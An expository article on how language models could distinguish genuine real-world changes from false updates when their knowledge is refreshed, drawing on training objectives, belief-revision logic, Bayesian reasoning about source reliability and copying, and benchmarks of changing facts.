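# Telling Real Change from Misinformation When Updating Language Models

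## How a language model learns facts and why they go out of date

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. Developers train these models on a huge collection of documents, and the models can then answer factual questions, such as who governs a country, when a war ended, or what the capital of France is. Some of those answers go out of date. To keep a model current, a developer has to train it on newer text or give it newer documents to read. Newer text may contradict older text because a fact has changed, such as who holds an office, or because somebody made the story up.

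A model whose training text ends in the middle of 2026 has learned that the prime minister of Morocco is Aziz Akhannouch and that the capital of France is Paris. The sentences "The prime minister of Morocco is Fatima Zahra Mansouri" and "The capital of France is Lyon" both contradict what it learned. The first is true, since King Mohammed VI appointed Mansouri in late September 2026, as allAfrica's *Morocco* (2026) reports, after her party came first in parliamentary elections, but the second is false. The standard way of training a model has no direct means of telling them apart.

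### Training on the next word

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to each candidate for the next one, and training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the usual formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single document it is

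$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" does come next, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.001 it would add 6.9. Training shifts the weights a little in whatever direction lowers the loss, then moves on to more text.

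A language model picks up facts because they help it predict text; nobody enters them by hand. Its stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights, without reading a document. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on where this knowledge is stored. According to that work, one part of a layer responds to a phrase such as "The capital city of France is", and the next part supplies an internal representation of "Paris".

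The formula uses only the text and the model's probabilities for that text, and has no term for truth. The model computes a score for every candidate token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$ if the token appeared and $p$ if it didn't. Suppose (treating each name as one token) that the model gives "Mansouri" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.001 each in their two sentences. Then both derivatives are −0.999, close to the limit of −1, so training pushes the new name's score up strongly in both sentences. A firmly learned old answer makes this push larger, because it makes the new name less probable.

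Over many documents, the pushes balance out when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 percent of otherwise identical passages ended in "Paris" and 30 percent in "Lyon", a model would reach the lowest possible loss by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as approximating the distribution of the training text, and notes that any large collection of text contains errors and half-truths. It also proves that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in an error-free collection appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model probably has similar trouble with a minister appointed last week, because few documents name the new minister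 and years of documents name the old one.

Training can favour true statements even when false ones are equally common, but in one set of experiments this advantage mostly disappeared when the errors were consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would put 50 percent of its probability on the correct solution. With random errors, a model of 86 million weights put 59.0 percent there. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure fell to 48.8 percent, and it stayed near 50 percent in models of up to 3 billion weights. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. Krestnikov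 also rewrote half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the models did not prefer the true versions. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and they did show some preference for the truth over one false rule of a different design. But a false update about France's capital would resemble the consistent errors, because it would name the same wrong city each time.

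Ravfogel and colleagues give the best counterargument, which is that tracking truth can lower a model's loss indirectly. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model that tracks whether a passage has been accurate so far can predict the rest of it better. In their toy version, each example contains two facts, which are both correct with probability $\rho$ and otherwise both random. With many possible answers, tracking accuracy reduces the loss on the second fact by the binary entropy of $\rho$, which is greatest when half the examples are correct. A one-layer model trained on such data developed an internal signal that separates true from false.

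Their evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict, but such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. The larger problem for updating is that the true answer in the toy model is defined as the one that appears most often in training for a given subject. By that standard "Lyon" is false, and so is "Mansouri" on the day of her appointment.

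### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is a date chosen so that its training data contains little or no text from after it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. Mansouri's appointment came after both dates, so neither model can have learned of it in training.

A model's stated cutoff date is less precise than it looks. *Dated Data* (2024) identified a model's effective cutoff for a source by finding which of its successive versions the model predicted best. These effective cutoffs were often far from the advertised ones, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't settle the question. *LLMLagBench* (2025)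 lists January 2025 as the developer's cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model itself answered April 2024, and the benchmark estimated boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024.

A fixed fact, such as the year a war ended, stays true after the cutoff. A changeable fact can have different true values on different dates, and its rate of change is the chance per unit of time that it takes a new value. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of official answers in well-known test sets that had gone out of date. One set gave Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, which the researchers updated to Milan. That answer also went out of date when Milan held its Games in February 2026.

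*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an exact definition. A fact has drifted, for a given model, if the right answer at the model's cutoff differs from the right answer now:

$$a^*(\phi, \tau_\theta) \neq a^*(\phi, t_{\text{now}})$$

Here $\phi$ is the fact, $\tau_\theta$ is the cutoff and $a^*$ is the correct answer on a given date. Whether a fact has drifted depends on the world and the cutoff, regardless of what the model learned. A stale answer is a model output that was once true and no longer is. For example, "Akhannouch" is a stale answer today, while the name of someone who never held the office is wrong but not stale.

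Making a language model bigger does not keep it from going out of date. In an early test, reported in *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text reaching into 2018 and 2019, then measured how well each predicted articles from those two years. On the largest news collection, the model trained on older text did 16 percent worse by perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The gap widened month by month, and it grew fastest for names and numbers. Larger models declined in the same way, and a smaller model trained on recent data could outperform one 60 percent larger that lacked it.

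### Ways to bring in newer facts

A developer who wants newer facts in the weights usually turns to continual pretraining, which is further training of an existing model on newly collected text with the same next-word objective. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with model answers. It generally uses the same loss, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards highly graded answers and can favour true ones when the grader can check them. Plain continual pretraining has no grader, and because its objective is still next-word prediction, it can also put false facts into a model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses it for that purpose.

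New training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes older training text into an update. Replay helps the model keep "Paris", but it also brings back articles that name Akhannouch. Recency weighting is any rule or habit that gives newer text more influence than older text. It helps the model learn "Mansouri", but it would help the model learn "Lyon" just as much if the false sentence were new.

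Direct editing changes chosen weights without a new round of training. The best-known methods in *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, a survey by Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), are ROME and MEMIT. ROME finds the middle layers that matter for one fact and solves a least-squares problem to change the answer stored there. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents and gives them to the model. A document may disagree with the model's stored knowledge, which is called a knowledge conflict. The term also covers disagreements between two documents or within the stored knowledge.

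Wang and colleagues compare the approaches by their practical merits. Continual training absorbs large amounts of text but gives little control over any single fact and takes a lot of computing. Editing is precise and takes little computing but is unsuited to bulk updates, and retrieval works even with models whose weights the user cannot change. The approaches also differ in where the truth of a claim is judged, which matters more for telling real change from misinformation. An editor has to specify that Morocco's prime minister is now Mansouri, so a person or another system has already judged the claim. In continual pretraining, nobody approves individual facts, and the only checking is done by filters on the incoming text. Retrieval splits the judgement between the search system and the model that reads the results.

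One event can also change the answers to many questions. Mansouri's appointment changed who leads Morocco's government, whether a woman has ever led it, and how many women in the Arab world have served as prime minister. According to *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), existing update methods mostly deal with isolated facts.

### Three explanations of a contradicting sentence

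New text can contradict what a model has learned for three reasons. In a genuine change, the world has changed and a value that was true is now out of date, as with Mansouri's appointment. In a correction, the world has stayed the same, but the earlier belief was wrong and the new text is right. For example, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 until 1956, when better preparations showed 46. In a false update, the text gives a new value for a fact whose old value still holds. "The capital of France is Lyon" is a false update whether its writer was lying, joking or confused.

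When a model accepts a new value, it should treat the old one differently depending on why the value changed. If the fact itself changed, the model should keep the old value with its dates, because Akhannouch is still the right answer to who was Morocco's prime minister in 2024. If the new value corrects an error, the old value was never right and is worth keeping only as a record of the mistake. A false update should not change the model's answer, although it may be useful for the model to learn that the claim is circulating.

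Locking the facts that seem fixed and letting only the others change can preserve errors, as it would have with the chromosome count of 48. It is also hard to tell which facts are safe to lock, since even a country's capital can change. In January 2026 Equatorial Guinea moved its capital from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz by presidential decree, as Daily Tribune's *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026) reports. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* page calls Malabo the capital, then reports the decree in the next sentence and adds that ministries still work from Malabo and Bata. A model trained on that page gets both the old and the new value from a careful source. The sentence about Lyon is wrong because of facts specific to France. A general rule that capitals don't change would reject it, but would also reject the true report of Equatorial Guinea's move.

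Some cases don't fit the scheme well. Suppose astronomers measure a star and find it larger than any in their catalogues, though the star itself hasn't grown. The finding corrects the answer to "What is the largest star?" but is a genuine change in the answer to "What is the largest known star?", since the previous record-holder was the largest known until then. Pluto is harder to classify. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes it, and the number of planets in the solar system went from nine to eight. Pluto had not changed, and older books contained no observational errors. It seems best to count this as a genuine change, because a convention changed, conventions are part of the world, and "nine" had been the accepted answer. Someone who thinks the new definition captures what planets were all along could reasonably call it a correction.

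### Two errors that pull against each other

An update process can fail by leaving a stale answer in place, as when the model still names Akhannouch. It can also produce an accepted falsehood, a false update that the model repeats, such as Lyon. A missed correction is strictly neither, because the old answer was never true, but like staleness, it comes from too much resistance to change. Both stale answers and accepted falsehoods do harm. In January 2026 some chatbots wrongly denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A system that accepted new claims more readily would have got this right, but it would also have repeated the next hoax.

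A rule designed to reduce only one of the two errors, stale answers or accepted falsehoods, tends to increase the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of new text contains 100 claims that contradict the model, of which 80 are genuine changes and 20 are false updates. Accepting everything leaves no stale answers and 20 accepted falsehoods, while refusing everything leaves 80 stale answers and no accepted falsehoods. A developer might require each claim to appear on five separate websites. If that stops 15 of the false updates, it may also stop 30 genuine changes, mostly in minor offices that few people write about. Changing the number of websites required reduces one error and increases the other. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related tension in training, where protecting old knowledge from being overwritten also preserves outdated facts, but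 it does not consider accepted falsehoods.

The trade-off also affects measurement. A model that always adopts the latest claim it was given would get a perfect score on a test containing only genuine changes, as would a model that never learns anything on a test containing only false updates.

Reducing both errors at once requires information that distinguishes the two kinds of claim, not just more or less skepticism toward every claim. Such information exists for the two example sentences. Morocco had held an election the week before, its constitution has the king choose a prime minister from the winning party, and the royal cabinet announced his choice. No comparable evidence supports the claim about Lyon.

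## What logic and probability say about a report that contradicts a belief

Long before language models, logicians and database researchers asked how a believer should respond to a report that contradicts an existing belief. They found good ways to distinguish correcting a mistaken belief from recording a change in the world. But their standard theories assume the report is true, so they cannot reject a false update. Bayesian probability can be used to reject one, but this requires estimates of how often the fact changes and how often its sources are wrong.

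### Revision and update

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM, in 1985. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. When a new sentence contradicts the set, the person adopts it and gives up only as many old beliefs as needed to stay consistent. As Friedman and Halpern note in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, the theory grew out of the philosophy of science. A scientist can safely assume that the laws of physics stay the same while she tests them, so revision suits corrections, such as the one to the chromosome count.

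*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts an example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The person must give up at least one of the three old beliefs, and logic alone doesn't settle which. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of how much each belief is worth keeping, but Almeida and Casals point out that AGM gives little guidance on where to get that ranking. Exact revision is also computationally intractable in the worst case.

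Arthur Keller and Marianne Winslett noticed in 1985 that databases often need a different operation. Suppose a database places Table 7 in Office 1, and a clerk enters that it is in Office 2. The natural reading is that somebody moved the table and the old entry was right when it was made. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave this operation, called belief update, its standard postulates in 1991. They had found a puzzle about a book and a magazine in which AGM revision gave an unreasonable answer, as Aravanis (2021) recounts. Their chapter *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, in a 1992 volume edited by Gärdenfors, gives the example of raising Joe's salary by 5 percent, which changes the recorded salary without implying that the old figure was wrong.

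Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, gives an example in which revision and update lead to different conclusions. Someone stands outside two rooms, A and B, and believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. A photograph then shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room. Under revision, the person concludes that the light in A is on too. Suppose instead that a robot enters B, where a motion sensor switches the light on if it was off. Under update, the person concludes that B's light is on but that A's could be either on or off. The person learns the same fact about B in both cases, but the photograph is evidence of how the lights already were, while the robot's visit may have changed one of them.

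In symbols, let $[K]$ be the situations the believer considers possible and $[\varphi]$ those in which the new sentence $\varphi$ is true. Revision uses a single ranking $\preceq_K$ of situations by how well they fit the old beliefs as a whole. Update uses a separate ranking $\preceq_w$ for each possible situation $w$, by how plausibly another situation could follow from it:

$$[K * \varphi] = \min([\varphi], \preceq_K) \qquad\qquad [K \diamond \varphi] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([\varphi], \preceq_w)$$

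In the photograph example, "both on" fits the new sentence, so revision keeps it and drops "both off". In the robot example, update applies the new sentence to each possibility separately, so "both on" stays as it is and "both off" becomes "only B on".

Lang shows in *Belief Update Revisited* that news of a new officeholder doesn't simply call for update, in the way that a corrected textbook calls for revision. In Lang's example, Alice heads the computer science lab on Monday and Bob heads the mathematics lab. On Tuesday a colleague hears that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads mathematics. Anyone would conclude that Bob resigned and Alice is still in her post. The usual update operators don't reach this conclusion, because they keep the possibility that Alice resigned and merely replace Bob with Charles within it. Lang's explanation is that these operators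 treat their input as an instruction to make something true, like an order to a robot, whereas a news report is an observation, which can rule out possibilities about the past.

Lang's remedy is to put dates on the facts and use revision. "Bob heads the mathematics lab on Monday" remains true whatever happens on Tuesday, so dated sentences describe a world that doesn't change.

Friedman and Halpern fit revision and update into one model, in which a believer starts with a prior ranking of whole histories, rather than momentary situations, by plausibility. A history specifies what is true at every moment. After each observation, the believer rules out the histories that don't fit it and accepts whatever holds in the most plausible ones left. This is conditioning, as in probability theory, but with an ordering in place of numbers. The result is revision if the prior excludes every history in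 which the facts change, so a believer who is told that Table 7 is in Office 2 concludes that it was there all along. The result is update if the prior allows facts to change but prefers histories in which anything unusual happens as late as possible, and the believer then concludes that someone has just moved the table.

The preference for late changes is a strong assumption. If a reader checks in January who holds an office and next checks in December, when there is a new name, the update prior dates the change to shortly before December, though it could as easily have come in March. Friedman and Halpern also show that when every fact includes a date, a system built for update comes very close to satisfying the postulates for revision. So much of the difference between update and revision depends on how the believer phrases the facts and on what the believer already assumed about whether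 such facts change.

### Accepting the report by assumption

Neither revision nor update allows a believer to reject "The capital of France is Lyon" as false. Both theories contain a postulate called success, which requires the believer to accept the new sentence. Under revision, the believer would conclude that Lyon was the capital all along, and under update, that France has moved its government there.

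The logicians made this assumption knowingly. Bonanno notes that the usual interpretation of both theories treats the information as entirely reliable. Friedman and Halpern build acceptance into their model by letting the believer observe only true things. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, write that AGM assumes the believer has some good reason to prefer the new information, and they add that preferring it is plainly the wrong policy in some situations. The assumption is reasonable when somebody has checked the input first, as when an employer approves a salary before a clerk enters it, but not in continual pretraining.

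Success also means that the order of reading determines which of two conflicting reports is believed. Under either theory, a believer who learns that Mansouri is prime minister and then reads an undated 2024 article naming Akhannouch must go back to believing that Akhannouch is. Dates solve this problem, because a dated article from 2024 only describes 2024. They don't help with the Lyon example, because a false sentence can carry today's date.

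The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls success the most controversial of AGM's basic postulates and describes several theories that drop it. In Makinson's screened revision, the believer protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any sentence that contradicts them. This formalizes locking the facts that seem fixed, and it can preserve errors in the same way. Credibility-limited revision accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves the beliefs unchanged.

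Update has similar variants. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, July 2026) starts from a framework by Fermé and colleagues that gives each possible situation its own set of situations that could credibly follow. In the paper's running example, a robot has orders to put a cup on the table and fill it, and the believer isn't sure whether the cup is already broken. Standard update can result in a broken but full cup on the table, because it must satisfy "success", the requirement that the believer accept the report that the order was carried out. Credibility-limited update avoids this by discarding the possibility that the cup was broken. It still formally satisfies success, but the believer ends up with contradictory beliefs if no starting situation allows the change. A consistent variant drops success and leaves the broken cup on the floor, rejecting the report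 for that case. The paper adds a selective version in which the believer accepts only the part of the report that can happen, so the broken cup moves to the table and stays empty.

Partial acceptance would be useful for text that mixes true and false claims. Given an invented article in which Morocco's new prime minister, Mansouri, moves the capital to Casablanca, a model should accept the appointment and keep Rabat as the capital. But the theory takes the sets of credible changes as given, and a change is either in the set or out of it. Equatorial Guinea's move shows that a country can change its capital. The French government could also move to Lyon, so the theory would accept the claim about Lyon too. Telling the two cases apart depends on how rarely capitals move and how good the evidence is, which are both matters of degree.

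### The chance that a reported change is real

Let $r$ be a fact's rate of change and $t$ the time since anyone last confirmed its value. Divide $t$ into $n$ short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about $1 - rt/n$, and the chance of no change in all of them is $(1 - rt/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-rt}$ as the intervals shrink. Before any report arrives, the chance that the fact has changed is therefore

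$$P(\text{change}) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Now a source reports a change. Suppose it would do so with probability $a$ if there had been a change and $b$ if there had not. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{a\,(1 - e^{-rt})}{a\,(1 - e^{-rt}) + b\,e^{-rt}}$$

This result is easier to use as odds, the probability of a change divided by the probability of no change. The odds after the report are $(a/b)(e^{rt} - 1)$, so each report multiplies the odds by $a/b$.

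The numbers in this example are illustrative. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.01$, one report multiplies the odds by 90. The example compares an office whose holders serve 5 years on average ($r = 0.2$ per year) with a national capital that changes once in 500 years ($r = 0.002$), each last confirmed half a year ago.

| Evidence | Office | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| One report | 0.90 | 0.08 |
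| One report and an exact copy of it | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Two reports, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Two independent reports | 0.999 | 0.89 |

A report from the same equally reliable source makes a new officeholder very likely but leaves a new capital very unlikely. With these numbers, a single report of a new officeholder becomes more likely true than false about 20 days after the last confirmation, and a single report of a new capital does so after about five and a half years. Whether 0.90 is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

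A second independent source multiplies the capital's odds by another 90 and lifts the probability to 0.89. An exact copy adds nothing, because a site that always repeats the first source would have carried the story whether or not it was true. Doubt about independence is surprisingly expensive. If there is a probability $c$ that the second source merely repeated the first, its report multiplies the odds by

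$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,a}{c + (1-c)\,b}$$

This is about 8 instead of 90 at $c = 0.1$, and less than 2 at $c = 0.5$. Even at $c = 0.1$, the probability that the capital has moved is only 0.43. A rule that counts websites will therefore badly overrate claims that spread by copying, as most news and most hoaxes do.

A more reliable source can make up for having fewer reports. Suppose a government's official gazette would wrongly announce a new capital with probability 0.0001. One notice in the gazette then raises the probability of a new capital to about 0.90, higher than two independent reports from the ordinary source would. Roughly the same reasoning applies to the presidential decree in Equatorial Guinea.

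The absence of further reports is also evidence. If the French capital really moved, the news would appear everywhere within a day. Suppose a second source of the ordinary kind has had time to report the move and hasn't. Its silence has probability 0.1 if the move is real and 0.99 if it isn't, so the odds of a real move shrink by a factor of about 10, and its probability falls from 0.08 to 0.009. In the first hours, silence is much weaker evidence. If the second source had only a 0.2 chance of reporting a real move by then, its silence lowers the probability only to 0.07.

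Many facts do not change at a constant rate. Elected offices change hands mostly after elections, and Morocco had just held one when the king appointed Mansouri. If the chance of a new prime minister in those weeks was 0.3 (again an invented figure), a single ordinary report would have raised it to 0.97. A developer could replace $r$ with a rate that depends on the calendar, but someone would still have to estimate it from records of how long such facts last.

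The formula also leaves out corrections. For a fixed fact, $r$ is zero, so the probability of a change stays at zero however many reports arrive. A believer who applied the formula to the chromosome count would never have moved from 48. Adding a small probability that the old belief was wrong from the start fixes this. If that probability is 0.001, it rises to about 0.08 after one ordinary report of a different value and to about 0.89 after two independent reports, much as for the capital. If sources report genuine changes and corrections equally readily, a report raises both possibilities by the same factor and cannot distinguish them. For the office, a genuine change was about 95 times as likely as an old error before the report, and it still is afterwards. In that case, whether to treat the new value as a change or a correction depends only on the prior, which agrees with Friedman and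 Halpern's account of revision and update.

### Constraints on how facts change

Some facts can change only in certain ways. The calculation can include this by splitting the prior chance of a change among the possible new values. If the old value is $u$, the prior for a specific new value $v$ is

$$P(\text{changed to } v) = (1 - e^{-rt})\; q(v \mid u)$$

where $q(v \mid u)$ is the chance that a change from $u$ leads to $v$. (This ignores the possibility of several changes since the last confirmation.) The Moroccan constitution, for instance, concentrates $q$ on members of the party that won the election.

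A record for most wins can only rise, unless someone annuls old results. If the record stands at 24 titles, a page that gives it as 22 is most likely out of date. The model should keep 24 as the current value and may learn that 22 was right at an earlier date. Similarly, a page that names a dead politician as the current minister is out of date or false, unless the report of the death was wrong. In both cases, the content of the claim shows that there is a problem, even if the page has no date and comes from a respectable source.

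Friedman and Halpern note that neither revision nor update can handle irreversible changes, such as death or the breaking of a glass vase, without an extension. In their framework the extension is straightforward, because the prior can exclude histories in which the dead revive. But excluding anything completely is risky. In 2012 cycling's governing body stripped Lance Armstrong of his seven Tour de France titles, and the record for most wins fell from seven to five. If $q$ had been exactly zero for a falling record, no amount of evidence could have persuaded the believer, so a very small value is safer.

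### Estimating source quality and copying together

The calculation so far assumes that we know how reliable the sources are and how they copy from each other. Database researchers have developed methods, called truth discovery, that estimate both from the data. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava, 2009) introduced one for facts that change over time. The method needs the update histories of several sources that describe the same items, such as directories that list which restaurants are open.

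The method measures each source's coverage, exactness and freshness. Coverage is how many of the real changes the source picks up, exactness is how well it avoids false values, and freshness is how quickly it catches up. These correspond to $a$, $b$ and the delay that makes early silence uninformative. A Bayesian model combines the sources, weighted by quality, into an estimated timeline of true values for each item. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, estimates whether and when one source copies another. The estimated values depend on which sources are good and independent, and those judgments depend in turn on the estimated values, so the method repeats the estimates in rounds until they settle.

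Copying is detectable mainly because copiers repeat mistakes. Suppose two sources are each wrong 1 percent of the time, with ten equally likely wrong values for each item. If they are independent, they share the same wrong value on about one item in 100,000. If one copies the other perfectly, they share a wrong value on one item in 100. A shared mistake is therefore 1,000 times as likely under copying, while a shared true value is only about 1.01 times as likely. A shared outdated value is weaker evidence of copying than a shared value that was never true, because two sources that are slow to update can show the same old value independently.

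Truth discovery is limited because it has no independent way to check what is true. If several sources repeat a falsehood and the method fails to detect that they are connected, it may treat the falsehood as true and rate the accurate source that disagrees as less reliable. It also needs many observations of the same sources on comparable items. Web text is much harder to use because pages often lack dates, one site may carry work by hundreds of authors, and a program first has to extract the claims from prose.

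Ordinary next-word training does none of this. Every copy of an article about Lyon pushes the model further towards predicting "Lyon", whereas the Bayesian calculation would count only the original. Developers can remove exact and near duplicates before training, but a rewritten copy may pass the filter.

### Whether a language model has beliefs to revise

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, take Bayesian reasoning as the standard for rational belief change and list 12 open problems in applying it to language models. Several concern the editing request, which typically consists of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and a target answer such as "London", without a source or any evidence. A Bayesian could not process this request, because it gives no basis for $a$ or $b$. Hase and colleagues add that tests of editing don't specify whether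 the model ought to defer to the request or resist it. A developer may well want the model to accept any change the developer makes but doubt false claims from users.

How much a report should change a model's belief also depends on the model's background beliefs. Suppose a model had learned that capitals move once a decade. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, one report about Lyon would rationally raise its belief to 0.82. The model would look gullible to an observer because its prior was wrong, even though it handled the report correctly. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its response.

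It is harder to say whose beliefs an edit is supposed to change. Training text comes from a huge number of authors, and on one view a language model simulates them without believing anything itself. A model that continues a newspaper article from 2024 is then correct to write that Akhannouch is prime minister. On another view the model resembles a database, and the people who built it are to blame for any inconsistency. Hase and colleagues reply that fine-tuning for truthful and consistent answers pushes a model towards a single view of the world, which may be enough for it to count as having beliefs, but they say nobody knows how far this has gone in current models. An edit may therefore fail to carry over to related questions because of the editing method, because the model can't stay consistent, or because it is still imitating its training text.

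Even if a model has beliefs, it may not have learned how to revise them. Pretraining uses a static collection of text and fine-tuning uses static human ratings, so neither requires the model to take in new facts properly over time. Hase and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect that a few training steps towards a new answer will revise the model's beliefs rationally. They mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that proved informative, which would be a partial exception.

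It is also unclear where to find a model's degree of belief. Suppose the evidence supports "Mansouri" with probability 0.90. A model could give the name a probability of 0.90, or it could produce the sentence "It is probably Mansouri, I am 90 percent sure" with near certainty. Training that adjusts the probability of the name may not change the stated confidence, and vice versa.

Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world, built from entries in the Wikidata database, so that they would know the right answer after each edit. They made some facts depend on others, so that someone who attended a school of architecture, for instance, was likely, but not certain, to be an architect. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gave the exact probabilities that a rational believer should hold after each edit. The edited language model's probabilities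 for related facts consistently differed from these. For example, changing where a person had studied could fail to change their likely occupation correctly. The sentences carry no dates, so the experiment could not test whether the language model would treat a new value as a change in the world or a correction.

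## Benchmarks of changing facts and what they leave untested

To test whether a model keeps up with changing facts, researchers usually compare two dated copies of a reference work such as Wikipedia. They count any difference between the copies as a change in the facts and use the newer copy as the answer key. Such tests measure outdated answers well, but they rarely measure whether a model accepts falsehoods, because the researchers assume the newer text is true.

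### Comparing dated snapshots

In a typical test, researchers sort facts into unchanged, changed and new ones, train a model on the newer text, and then ask it about all three groups. The questions about unchanged facts test for catastrophic forgetting, and the others measure how much the model has learned.

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) did this with T5, a model with 737 million weights. The model's original training text dated from 2019 and 2020, and the update consisted of 221,779 more recent news articles. The test used fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about where Dante was born. Of these, 17,474 were about facts that should stay the same, 924 about facts on which the old and new text disagreed, and 797 about facts found only in the new text.

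Jang and colleagues combined the results into a ratio of forgetting to learning. For a single update it is

$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\max(0, F)}{\max(0, U) + \max(0, A)}$$

where $F$ is the drop in accuracy on unchanging facts, $U$ is the gain on updated facts and $A$ is the gain on new ones. Ordinary continual pretraining cut accuracy on unchanging facts from 24.17 to 12.89 percent. It raised accuracy on updated facts from 1.62 to 10.17 percent and on new facts from 1.88 to 3.77 percent. The ratio is therefore 11.28 / (8.55 + 1.89), or 1.08, so the model lost slightly more than it gained. The best method froze the encoder, the part of T5 that reads the input, and trained a small second encoder along with the rest of the model, which brought the ratio down to 0.28. A replay method had the worst ratio, 1.74, mainly because the model learned much less of the new material.

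The definitions behind these groups do not account for false updates. Jang and colleagues define unchanging knowledge as information that cannot conflict with the new text, and outdated knowledge as information on which the old and new text conflict. If one of the news articles had said Dante was born in Rome, "Florence" would have counted as outdated. The researchers hired 11 experts to check the updated and new items, so such errors were probably rare. But the checking kept falsehoods out of the test, so the test could not show how a model responds to them.

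A year later, *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) automated the procedure. A program compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from August to December 2021 and kept only new or altered sentences, about 350 million tokens a month out of 4.6 billion. The questions came from Wikidata, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A fact counted as unchanged if the previous month's snapshot contained the same three parts, and otherwise as changed.

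In the first month, training GPT-2 (774 million weights) on the altered sentences lowered its perplexity on changed facts from 365 to 284, but raised it on unchanged facts from 386 to 409. Training on the whole new snapshot took about ten times as long and barely changed either perplexity.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit to Wikipedia need not reflect a change in the world. An editor may be adding something that has been true for decades or fixing a mistake, so the "changed" group mixes real changes with late additions and corrections. A false edit that stood in both Wikipedia and Wikidata on the day of the snapshot would count as a right answer. The benchmark also ignores deletions. Jang and colleagues suggest that future work use them, since editors often delete a statement because it is wrong.

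FreshQA (2023) relies on people instead of automatic comparison. People wrote its 600 questions and regularly update the answers. Some of the questions contain a false premise, and a model gets credit only if it points this out. "When did France move its capital to Lyon?" would be a question of this type. These questions test whether a model resists falsehoods in a question, but not whether it resists falsehoods in the text it learns from. A model could pass by noticing that the premise contradicts its stored knowledge, but the same method would lead it to reject a true premise about last week's news.

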